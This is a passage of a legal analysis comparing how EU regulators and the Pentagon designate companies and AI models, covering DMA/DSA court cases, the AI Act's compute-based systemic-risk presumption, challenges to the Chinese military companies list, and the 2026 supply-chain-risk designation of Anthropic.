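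ByteDance appealed in September 2024 on grounds that include the standard of proof and the excused violations of its right to be heard (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 26 September 2024 by Bytedance Ltd*, 2024). On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the judges but does not bind them, proposed dismissing the appeal. In his view, rebuttal arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses" (Schrepel, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, 2026). He also thought the Commission must open an investigation once a company meets this standard. The court had not asked him about those violations, and the appeal was still pending when Schrepel wrote on 19 October.

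Schrepel criticizes the standard. He searched 1,061 EU judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling. He points out that in ordinary competition law, the authority has to prove its case and the company can bring new evidence to court. Under the DMA as Biondi reads it, the company has to prove its case and must put all its evidence in the notification.

The comparison is accurate, but EU legislators adopted the DMA because competition cases required long investigations and came after the damage. A presumption is a reasonable way to save time if the number is a good indicator of what the law is meant to address. A service with 125 million users is very likely to matter to the businesses that advertise on it. It is harder to tell whether the amount of computation used to train a model is as good an indicator of danger, and the answer depends on the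 technical evidence discussed later.

### Disputes about the count

When designation depends on a number, companies argue about what it should include. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and hosts other sellers on its site. The DSA covers only the second activity. Zalando therefore argued that the Commission should not count people who bought only from Zalando itself, as Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* explains.

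In September 2025, the General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge to its classification as a very large online platform (VLOP). Zalando could not tell which users had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission could assume that all of them had, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*. heise online's *Classification as VLOP* puts the total at 83 million users. Zalando said it would appeal. Under the ruling, a company without good records may lose a dispute over its user count even if the true figure is lower than the Commission's.

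Other companies have failed with similar arguments. Meta wanted the Commission to exclude Facebook users when counting users of its messaging service, Messenger. Apple argued that the versions of its App Store for different devices were separate services. In July 2026 the General Court held that the versions all connect app developers with users and are one service, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

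Amazon had reported more than 45 million users (Pingen 2025, in *GC*), but it challenged the threshold itself, arguing that the DSA's criterion for designation was illegal (Global Freedom of Expression 2026). The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It accepted that the DSA could interfere with Amazon's fundamental rights but found the interference justified, according to BEUC (2025), a consumer organisation that intervened on the Commission's side. Amazon said it intended to appeal (AFP, *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025). Judges give legislators wide latitude to set such thresholds, so an AI provider would probably lose too if it mainly argued that 10^25 operations is the wrong number.

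Meta won one case, over Marketplace, the part of Facebook where people buy and sell goods. Marketplace fell under the DMA only if businesses used it to sell to consumers. The Commission had identified business sellers by how many listings they posted. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited the number of listings per user, which made that method useless. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years and said little about the change.

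The General Court annulled this part of the designation in June 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release on the judgment, describes the Commission's reasons as partly hypothetical and incomplete. The law firm De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* explains that the Commission may use past data to decide whether a service crossed the user thresholds, but must use current facts to decide what kind of service it is.

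Meta gained little from winning. The Commission had already removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025, because the service no longer had enough business users, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026).

### How the AI Act classifies a model

The AI Act defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

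A model can enter the class in two ways under Article 51. It enters automatically if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its provider used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total to train it. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetical step, such as multiplying two numbers. The Commission can also place a model in the class by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, however much computing went into it.

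Training compute is a convenient legal measure because a provider has to reserve chips before training starts and can calculate the total in advance, whereas capabilities only become clear after testing. The Commission notes in its answers to common questions about the Act that it can also change the threshold without new legislation.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure, which the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus left essentially unchanged. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notification may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can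 also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification.

| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act | AI Act, computing route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 45 million monthly users | Turnover or value, and user numbers | 10^25 operations in training |
| Can the company argue that it should not be in the class? | No | Yes, with its notification | Yes, with its notification |
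| Is there a middle stage? | No | Market investigation | No |
| Deadline for the Commission's answer | None needed | 45 working days | None in Article 52 |
| Way out later | Stay below the threshold for a year | Request on changed facts, and a review at least every three years | None in Article 52 |

The AI Act's rebuttal test omits the word "manifestly", on which the court relied in ByteDance's case, but the test is not necessarily easier to meet. Under the DMA, a company only has to put the presumption seriously in question to get an investigation. An AI provider has to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk at the outset, because no investigation follows.

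### Designation below the threshold

The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it on general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model meets the Article 51 conditions seems a more natural starting point for designation. This should make little practical difference, since the Commission can act without an alert.

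Annex XIII lists the criteria that the Commission uses:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computing used for training, or an indication of it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, for example biological sequences;
- test results and capabilities, including how independently the model can act and which tools it can use;
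- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This matters for models that can act on a computer for hours unsupervised, because a provider can add that ability with far less computing power than it takes to train the original model.

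Most of the other criteria measure size or popularity. A decision based on them alone would be vulnerable in court, since a model with many parameters and many customers may still be less capable than the leading ones. The Commission would need to explain how its findings under Annex XIII show capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. After the Marketplace ruling, it would also have to address recent changes to the model. If a provider had disabled a model's access to tools a month before the decision, the Commission would have to explain why any earlier tests it relied on were still valid.

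The Commission may have difficulty getting evidence about a model before designating it. Under Article 92, it can test a model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the class. Neither purpose clearly covers an unclassified model below the threshold whose provider has broken no rule. The Commission can request documents from the provider and test any model on public sale, but it may not be able to inspect the model's internal workings until it has designated the model.

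A provider whose model the Commission designates on the basis of Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. This is shorter than the two years a group on the American terrorist list must wait, but many models are no longer their provider's newest after six months. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

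### A provider contests the presumption

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model that it hopes to sell mainly for translation. The model will have 110 billion parameters and learn from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (1.1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^24

That is 1 per cent below the threshold. But the company also plans to train the model further to follow instructions, which will take another 5 × 10^23 operations. The Act counts the cumulative amount, so the total is 1.04 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

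The directors approve this plan on Friday 4 September 2026. They now know that the model will cross the threshold, so the two-week period starts on the next working day, Monday 7 September, even though training will not finish until January.

The company could argue that some computing should be left out of the count, such as the computing an older model used to write part of the training text. After *Zalando*, it would need records that separate this computing from the rest. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that the model falls below the computing threshold, and the Commission could still designate the model under Annex XIII.

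The provider could instead argue that its model will not have high-impact capabilities, because it will be much worse than the leading models at programming, biology and working independently. Article 52 refers to a model that meets the requirement but, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, which is not quite the same argument. But the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities, so it would be strange if a provider could not rebut that presumption directly. A careful provider would argue both that the model lacks these capabilities and that its particular characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk.

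An argument about how the company trained the model, for example that it left out scientific papers on dangerous viruses, would be relevant even without numbers. The strength of an argument about safeguards would depend on where the safeguards are. Article 52 refers to the model's own characteristics, and the Commission regards a user interface as part of the system built around a model. A filter in the company's app might therefore count for little, especially if business customers can use the model without it. Objections that testing costs too much or that the threshold is arbitrary would probably fail.

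The company's biggest problem is timing. It has to submit its arguments with the notification, which is due in September, but it will not have a finished model to test until January, so it can offer only forecasts based on smaller models. Under the DMA, Biondi would not let a company add evidence after the notification. That is fairly harsh even for a platform, which at least has years of data about itself. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, a provider that meets the deadline will have to rebut the presumption before it knows what its model can do.

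The Commission could avoid this by accepting test results until it makes its decision. Article 52 does not forbid this, and because the decision has no deadline, the Commission could wait for the results. The provider should ask for this in its notification. But Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers the arguments, so the provider would still have to prepare to comply.

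If the Commission rejects the company's arguments, the company has no express right to a reassessment. Article 52 gives that right only to providers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII. This is hard to justify, because high-impact capabilities are defined by reference to the most advanced models of the day. In two years the translation model may be far behind those models and still be over the threshold, since the amount of computing used to train a model can never fall, whereas a platform can lose users, as Marketplace did. The Commission could raise the threshold for everyone, and the company could ask for a fresh decision on new facts, but the AI Act sets no deadline for answering such a request.

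### Is there a hearing before designation?

In July 2026 the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules under the AI Act for testing models and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. If its outside lawyers and technical experts promise not to share the file with the company, they can normally see all of it without redactions, except for internal and certain confidential official documents. The provider can also object to an expert the Commission has appointed to test its model if it doubts the expert's independence.

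None of these safeguards applies to designation. But a general rule in the regulation requires the Commission to consider the right to be heard when it sets a deadline under the AI Act, and allows it to extend that deadline on request. This could help a provider that the Commission has invited to comment on a proposed designation. It would not extend the two-week limit for notification, because the Act itself sets that limit.

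Article 94 of the AI Act may fill part of the gap. It gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which mostly concerns unsafe products. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and must normally give the company at least ten working days to be heard beforehand. In urgent cases they can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. On a broad reading, a designation is such a measure. But the Commission could argue that Article 94 does not apply to designation, because the article is in the part of the Act on supervision and enforcement, while designation is in an earlier chapter.

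Even if that argument succeeded, the provider would still have the general right to be heard under Article 41 of the Charter. The ByteDance ruling is a strong precedent because the DMA also lacked an express hearing for the designation in question. On the computing route, the provider can make its case in its notification, but the Commission would have to disclose any new facts it intended to use against the provider. When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, there may be no notification, so it would have to tell the provider what it proposed to find, and on what evidence, before deciding.

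The Commission can reasonably argue that a fine calls for more procedure than a duty to test a model. A provider whose model is classified by its training compute also knows that figure better than anyone else. This argument is weaker for designations under Annex XIII, which may depend on test results that the provider has never seen. The Commission already has a workable procedure for sharing such results with outside experts in proceedings over fines, and it could offer the same access before a designation without new legislation.

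### Going to the General Court

A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court within two months and ten days of receiving it. A model over the threshold enters the class automatically, so a provider that notifies the Commission without offering arguments against classification may have no decision to challenge. If it offers arguments and the Commission rejects them, it can challenge the rejection. It should present its full case to the Commission, because in ByteDance's case the General Court refused to consider rebuttal evidence that the company had not given to the Commission.

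The Commission has no deadline for answering. If it does not answer, the provider can formally call on it to act and, after two months of silence, sue for failure to act, but this remedy is slow.

In court, the provider could dispute the facts, the hearing, or the Commission's reasoning and reading of the Act. Judges would check whether the Commission had described the test results correctly, but would mostly defer to its technical judgments. The platform cases suggest that a provider would do best to identify a specific fact the Commission ignored and explain why it could have changed the outcome, which is how Meta won on Marketplace.

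The time courts take would be a problem for AI providers. ByteDance got a judgment in eight months because the General Court agreed to an expedited procedure, for which the company dropped some of its arguments. Zalando sued on 27 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Filed lawsuit against the European Commission's designation of Zalando*, and waited more than two years for a judgment. In that time, an AI provider would probably have replaced the designated model.

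The designation stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it, which requires the company to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The court refused ByteDance's request for a suspension in February 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission had argued that financial harm counts only if it threatens the company's survival or would substantially affect its market share. A large AI provider could hardly claim that the cost of testing would do either, but a small one might, particularly if it had to delay the release of its only product.

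A provider that won in court would not necessarily get its model out of the systemic-risk class. If the court annulled the Commission's rejection of the provider's arguments, the Commission would have to reconsider them, but the presumption would still apply because the model would still exceed 10^25 operations. An annulment would remove a model from the class only if the Commission had designated it under Annex XIII, and only until the Commission made a sounder decision.

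## The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, 2021 to 2026

The Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Several companies that sell phones, drones or car sensors have sued over the list and deny any ties to China's armed forces.

The list began with a 1998 statute that the Pentagon hardly used until 2020. That November, President Trump barred Americans from investing in the listed companies, which gave the companies a reason to sue. The Pentagon added the phone maker Xiaomi in January 2021. Its main evidence was that Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G networks and artificial intelligence, and that its founder, Lei Jun, had received a Chinese government award for entrepreneurs. A federal trial court in Washington blocked the designation in March. Hundreds of other business people had won the same award, and the technologies had obvious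 civilian uses, so the evidence did little to show that the Chinese state or army controlled the company. In May the same judge blocked the designation of Luokung, a mapping company, for similar reasons.

Both companies benefited because the judge read "affiliated with" narrowly, to mean something close to control. Congress has since written a much broader definition for the current list, so a company in Xiaomi's position would now find it harder to win on that point.

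### What a listing does

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 created the present list, which the Pentagon must revise at least once a year. It covers companies that the Chinese military or certain state bodies own or control, and "military-civil fusion contributors", which are civilian businesses that help China's defence industry. At first the section only required a report to Congress and the public. Congress has since attached several consequences to a listing:

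- Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to buy directly from a listed company or a company it controls. A year later the ban will extend to listed companies' products that reach the Pentagon through other contractors.
- The Pentagon may not contract with a company whose lobbyist also represents a listed company.
- The Department of Homeland Security may not contract with listed companies, and the Department of Energy may not give them certain grants and loans.
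- A biotechnology company on the list may also end up on a second list, whose members' products and services federal agencies and their contractors will have to avoid.

The law firm Cleary (2026) expects the biotechnology restrictions to take effect only in mid-to-late 2028. Private customers without federal contracts may deal with a listed company as before.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 names and removed 10, which brought the list to 188, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026). The new names included the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, and the carmaker BYD.

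Congress amended section 1260H in December 2024. The amendment extended it to companies "affiliated with" the listed state bodies, defined as having a "close formal or informal association" with them. It also required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company it names. The Pentagon may now submit classified information it relied on to the judge without showing it to the company. The section still does not require the Pentagon to warn a company or hear from it before listing it.

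### DJI and the blacked-out explanation

DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones. The Pentagon listed it without warning in October 2022, refused its petition for removal, and listed it again in January 2024 and January 2025. DJI sued, and in September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of that ruling on 14 August 2026 but reversed one part, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026).

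DJI's due process claim failed because, to satisfy the stigma-plus rule, the company argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its trade. It mentioned that it could not contract with the Pentagon but did not develop the point, so the court treated that argument as forfeited. DJI had lost some large customers, and several states had stopped their agencies from using its drones. But by its own account it was still the market leader, and the court cited testimony that it held 90 per cent of the global consumer market. A leading AI provider would have the same trouble proving that a label had largely shut it out of its trade.

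The judges then accepted rather thin evidence for one of the Pentagon's findings, that DJI was knowingly receiving Chinese government assistance through a programme linked to military planning. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and the Pentagon cited a news article reporting that such centres enjoy cash subsidies and tax benefits. DJI answered that being eligible for a subsidy is not the same as getting one. The court thought the evidence was enough under substantial-evidence review, because the Pentagon could reasonably infer that a company with access to tax breaks was using them, especially as the article described DJI's history of seeking other subsidies.

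DJI's brief also said that the company had never received assistance through this programme. The court gave the statement no weight because it was only a lawyer's assertion. If the Pentagon had shown DJI the article before deciding, the company could have answered with accounts and sworn statements, which would have been part of the record the judges reviewed. Weak evidence can survive in court partly because the agency gave no one a chance to contradict it.

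DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which it said had the same recognition and made products with military uses. The court replied that an agency has to explain why it treats similar companies differently only if it has considered them. Otherwise the agency could not list anyone without "first scouring the earth" for comparable cases. On this reasoning, an AI provider could not defeat a designation merely by naming a rival with an equally capable model. It would have a better argument if the agency had tested both models and designated only one.

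DJI won on its last point. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon also had to find that DJI "contributes to the Chinese defense industrial base". The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but officials had redacted everything except the heading in the version DJI received. The trial judge, Paul Friedman, did not read the classified version. He upheld the finding based on the government's legal arguments and facts from elsewhere in the report.

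The D.C. Circuit held that he could not do this, because only the agency's own grounds count, as in *MetLife*. Judge Bradley Garcia, writing for the court, pointed out that the hidden explanation might have nothing to do with the facts the government's lawyers were now citing. The government asked the appeals judges to read the classified report themselves, but they left that to Friedman. He may now read it and decide whether it supports the finding and whether DJI or its lawyers can have some access to it. One of those lawyers has a top-secret security clearance, according to an interview in Todd's *Litigators of the Week* (2026).

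The Pentagon may therefore still win on reasons that DJI never sees. Under the ruling, a judge may not guess at a secret explanation, but the agency does not have to publish it. An agency that regulates AI will want to withhold some test details, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help others do the same. Under *DJI*, that agency would have to either state a sufficient reason publicly or have the judge read the secret one.

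### Hesai and the right to notice

Hesai makes lidar, laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The Pentagon listed it on 31 January 2024, and the company found out from the published list. In March, Hesai sent the Pentagon a detailed letter and a sworn declaration from its chief executive. It sued in May and asked the court to consider these documents. Friedman, who also heard this case, refused because the Pentagon did not have them when it decided to list Hesai.

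The D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai on 18 August 2026, four days after *DJI*. Garcia wrote both opinions, but the other two judges were different. Hesai argued that federal law automatically excludes a listed company from certain contracts and financial assistance, an argument DJI had forfeited. That exclusion, together with the damage to Hesai's reputation, was enough to trigger due process.

The court then held that the rule from *NCRI* and the later *PMOI* and *Ralls* cases also applies to the Pentagon's list. The rule requires prior notice and a chance to answer the unclassified evidence, and the Pentagon had given Hesai neither before relisting it in October 2024.

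The government argued, and Friedman had agreed, that the error was harmless because Hesai had not said what else it would have submitted. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument, as it had in the PMOI's 2010 case. It did not matter that Hesai knew the reasons for its first listing, because the Pentagon had added new ones.

Hesai still remained on the list, because the court ordered remand without vacatur, as it had in the PMOI's cases. James Tysse, who argued the case for Hesai, told Todd that this was the most likely result under the court's precedents, and described the new notice requirement as "a permanent constraint on the government going forward". The ruling may therefore help companies that the Pentagon has not yet listed more than it helps Hesai.

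### Does notice help companies hide?

The government's best argument against prior notice, made in its brief in the *Hesai* appeal, was that a company with advance warning could spin off assets into new entities, conceal its ownership or otherwise hide its ties to a foreign government. The worry is plausible because a listing depends on ownership and affiliation, which a company can rearrange. If a privately held firm moved its business to a new company during the notice period, the Pentagon might list an empty shell. Officials in Washington would also find it hard to trace such a move through Chinese records.

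The court held that the government had to explain how notice to this particular company would lead to evasion, though it did not reject this argument in principle. Hesai's parent company trades on Nasdaq and has to disclose a good deal about its ownership. Hesai also knew that the Pentagon was interested in it, because it was already on the list. The government did not say how a second warning would have given Hesai more reason to hide.

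Another weakness of the evasion argument is that the Pentagon should have collected and saved its evidence by the time it sends a notice. The company can't erase that evidence, though it can make later changes harder to trace. If the company really sells a subsidiary with military ties, the law has achieved something. The notice could also require the company to report any restructuring while the decision is pending, which would solve part of the problem with little added burden.

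The Pentagon also accidentally warned some companies. Cleary notes that it released an updated list in February 2026 and withdrew it within an hour. Many of the companies on it appeared again in the June list, so they had almost four months to hide evidence. If any of them did, that would support the urgency exception much better than a general prediction that companies would. An AI provider might alter its model after receiving notice, but the agency could keep a copy of the version it had tested.

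### Winning against an old list

The Pentagon may replace a listing decision before a judge can rule on the company's challenge to it. Eleven days before Hesai's hearing, scheduled for 24 September 2024, the Pentagon asked for a postponement because it had received new information. On 15 October it took Hesai off the list and put it back the same day. According to *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the trial court's later ruling for the government, the first listing relied on one of the statute's definitions of a military-civil fusion contributor, and the second relied on four. The Pentagon also added a separate finding that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry, a finding it had previously thought unnecessary.

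Hesai lost its challenge to its October 2024 listing in July 2025 and appealed. In June 2026, three months after the appeal hearing, the Pentagon published its next list, which included Hesai for newly stated reasons. Hesai won the appeal in August, but the ruling covered only the October 2024 listing, so both sides had to start again on the new one. DJI's case was similar. The company first sued over the January 2024 list, had to amend its claim after the January 2025 list, and was waiting for the appeal judgment when the June 2026 list appeared.

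This raised the question of whether the lawsuit over an earlier list was moot, meaning that no court order could make a practical difference. American courts decide only live disputes, so if every new list made the lawsuit over the previous one moot, the Pentagon could avoid an appeal ruling indefinitely by publishing on schedule. In *DJI*, the D.C. Circuit held that the case was still live because the government had not argued otherwise, an old listing might still be damaging the company's reputation, and the Pentagon might repeat the conduct DJI was challenging. The court applied the same reasoning to Hesai and noted that the Pentagon might already have repeated its failure to give notice. But in DJI's case, it left open the possibility that the parties could still establish mootness in the trial court.

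Relisting Hesai in 2026 also weakened its remedy. The court acknowledged that the new listing arguably reduced the security risk of cancelling the 2024 designation. But it added that cancelling would now do less for Hesai, and it left the 2024 designation in force. The Pentagon had therefore lost very little by skipping the notice in 2024. If the Pentagon again gave Hesai no chance to respond, Hesai would have a strong challenge to the 2026 listing, but it would need more litigation unless the Pentagon corrected the error itself.

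The Pentagon can defend repeated relisting. Congress requires it to update the list using the latest information, and officials who find better evidence during a lawsuit should not have to ignore it. The public also benefits when a company's objections lead the Pentagon to replace a poor explanation with a sound one. In Hesai's case, the Pentagon used the company's arguments to prepare a stronger decision but wrongly adopted it without letting the company answer the new material. It could have used the same evidence lawfully if it had sent Hesai the new file in September 2024 and waited a month for a reply.

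This problem would probably be worse for AI providers, since they often replace their models within a year. A provider might win a case about a model it no longer sells, while its newer model remained designated on the basis of different tests.

### WuXi AppTec and the misread percentage

One company did get off the list, and it took five months. WuXi AppTec does research and manufacturing for drug companies, and its more than 1,000 American customers supplied about 70 per cent of its revenue in 2025. The Pentagon posted the list with WuXi's name on 8 June 2026, and the company sued three days later. On 7 August, Chief Judge James Boasberg granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily stopped the government from enforcing the designation while the case continued. His opinion in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) examines the Pentagon's evidence source by source.

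Before its designation, WuXi briefed Pentagon officials in August 2024 and answered their follow-up questions in writing. It met them again in November 2025, unaware that the Deputy Secretary of Defense had told Congress a month earlier that WuXi should be on the list. The Pentagon published a one-sentence justification, stating that a Chinese state-assets agency indirectly owned WuXi and that the company had indirect affiliations with a defence-science agency and the army. WuXi first saw the internal report supporting that sentence when the government produced it in court.

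The Pentagon misread its source for the report's first finding, that AVIC, a state-owned aerospace group, held 5.32 per cent of WuXi through an investment fund. The figure was the share of the fund's own money invested in WuXi, not the share of WuXi that the fund owned. WuXi calculated that a 5.32 per cent stake would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, over forty times the fund's total assets. It put the fund's real holding at about $200,000, or 0.001 per cent of the company. Boasberg could see that the report was wrong without adopting WuXi's figures, which came from outside the Pentagon's record.

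The other two findings relied on a Chinese government table of approvals for clinical drug studies. The Pentagon wrote that WuXi had received approvals to conduct studies in partnership with universities under the defence-science agency and with an army hospital. But the table listed other organisations, mostly global drug companies, as the applicants, and listed WuXi or a subsidiary only as an outside laboratory. The applicant for one study was the University of Michigan, which Boasberg said would also be a Chinese military company by the Pentagon's logic.

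The judge concluded that WuXi would probably succeed in showing that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. He quoted the Xiaomi ruling's comment that such errors "do not inspire confidence in the fastidiousness" of the agency's work. Courts defer heavily to national-security judgments, but he saw none to defer to where the Pentagon had misstated its sources. He did not decide whether a tiny shareholding or work as an outside laboratory could ever justify a listing, because the Pentagon had not considered either question.

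This case is the clearest evidence that prior notice is valuable. Finding the mistake about the fund required neither a trial nor a security clearance, and WuXi could have corrected it in a short letter if the Pentagon had shown it the report. The two earlier meetings did not help, because WuXi could not have known which sources the officials would misread. Boasberg did not rule on WuXi's due process claim, and the D.C. Circuit decided *Hesai* eleven days later.

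WuXi could get an injunction because it had also shown harm that winning the case later would not repair. Customers had cancelled projects or begun moving them to competitors, and a drug company that has spent months qualifying a new laboratory is unlikely to switch back. The government is generally immune from claims for damages, so WuXi could not recover the lost income. The government replied that the documented losses were small compared with WuXi's annual revenue of $6.7 billion. Boasberg thought the losses were substantial enough and still growing.

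On 10 November the Pentagon published a notice removing WuXi from the list to comply with the order. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), the notice leaves the Pentagon free to list the company again on other or additional grounds. Boasberg had said the same. Even so, his order gave WuXi relief before most of its customers had left, which Hesai and DJI did not get from their appeals. Other companies may struggle to repeat this. The Pentagon had used no classified evidence against WuXi, and all three of its findings contained mistakes that a judge could check by reading the sources.

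Alibaba has had a narrower success. On 26 October 2026 a federal judge ordered the government not to deny Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026). The restriction makes it harder for a listed company to hire lobbyists to argue its case to officials. A source told Baptista and Chen that Alibaba had dismissed dozens of lobbyists after its listing. Two BYD subsidiaries have challenged the same restriction under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to petition the government. Alibaba remains on the list and is still contesting its designation.

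## Two courts on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026

Unlike the companies on the Chinese list, Anthropic is American, and the Pentagon had cleared it for top-secret work. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. This was the first designation of a frontier-model supplier to reach American courts. In August a federal trial court in San Francisco struck down the designation under one statute, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other. The case names refer to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

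### From contract talks to a designation

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a largely undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could select and attack a target without a human decision.

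That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon replied, in effect, that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier has no business adding limits of its own. Events then moved quickly:

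- On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and ended with "This decision is final."
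- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, and Anthropic received it the next day. It covered all of the company's affiliates, products and services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).
- On 9 March Anthropic sued in both courts.

On the morning Anthropic received the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

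### Two statutes for one label

Congress wrote both statutes, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41, to keep sabotaged equipment out of government computer systems. Anthropic had to sue twice because section 1327 of title 41 allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges to section 4713 decisions, and no such rule applies to section 3252.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
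|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The Secretary of War, for national security systems | The head of a federal agency, for covered information technology |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
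| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing this risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, and the kinds of procurement action the agency may take |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required | Before the decision, with a chance to respond |
| Urgency exception | None, since no notice is required | The agency may delay notice for an urgent national security interest, but must give it as soon as practicable afterwards |
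| Court | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Section 3252 relies on checks inside the government instead of notice to the supplier. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary responsible for intelligence. Congress probably left out notice because it had in mind foreign saboteurs, who mostly have no due process rights.

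Section 3252 also bars courts from reviewing action taken "under such authority" if the Secretary limits disclosure of his decision. Lawfare, a legal website, argued that this might protect only the choice to keep something secret, not the designation itself. This question mattered little because the government filed its whole record on the public docket.

### The four-page memorandum

Judge Rita Lin ruled on the section 3252 designation on 27 August. She also ruled on the two announcements of 27 February, so her case was much wider than the one in Washington.

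Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's entire rationale in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. Michael was also the official negotiating with Amodei. His main concern was that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. He warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its terms and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

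Once a copy of Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic can't see what users type, change the model or switch it off, so it cannot do what Michael feared. The model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this account. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he submitted another declaration that discussed only the danger of updates, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

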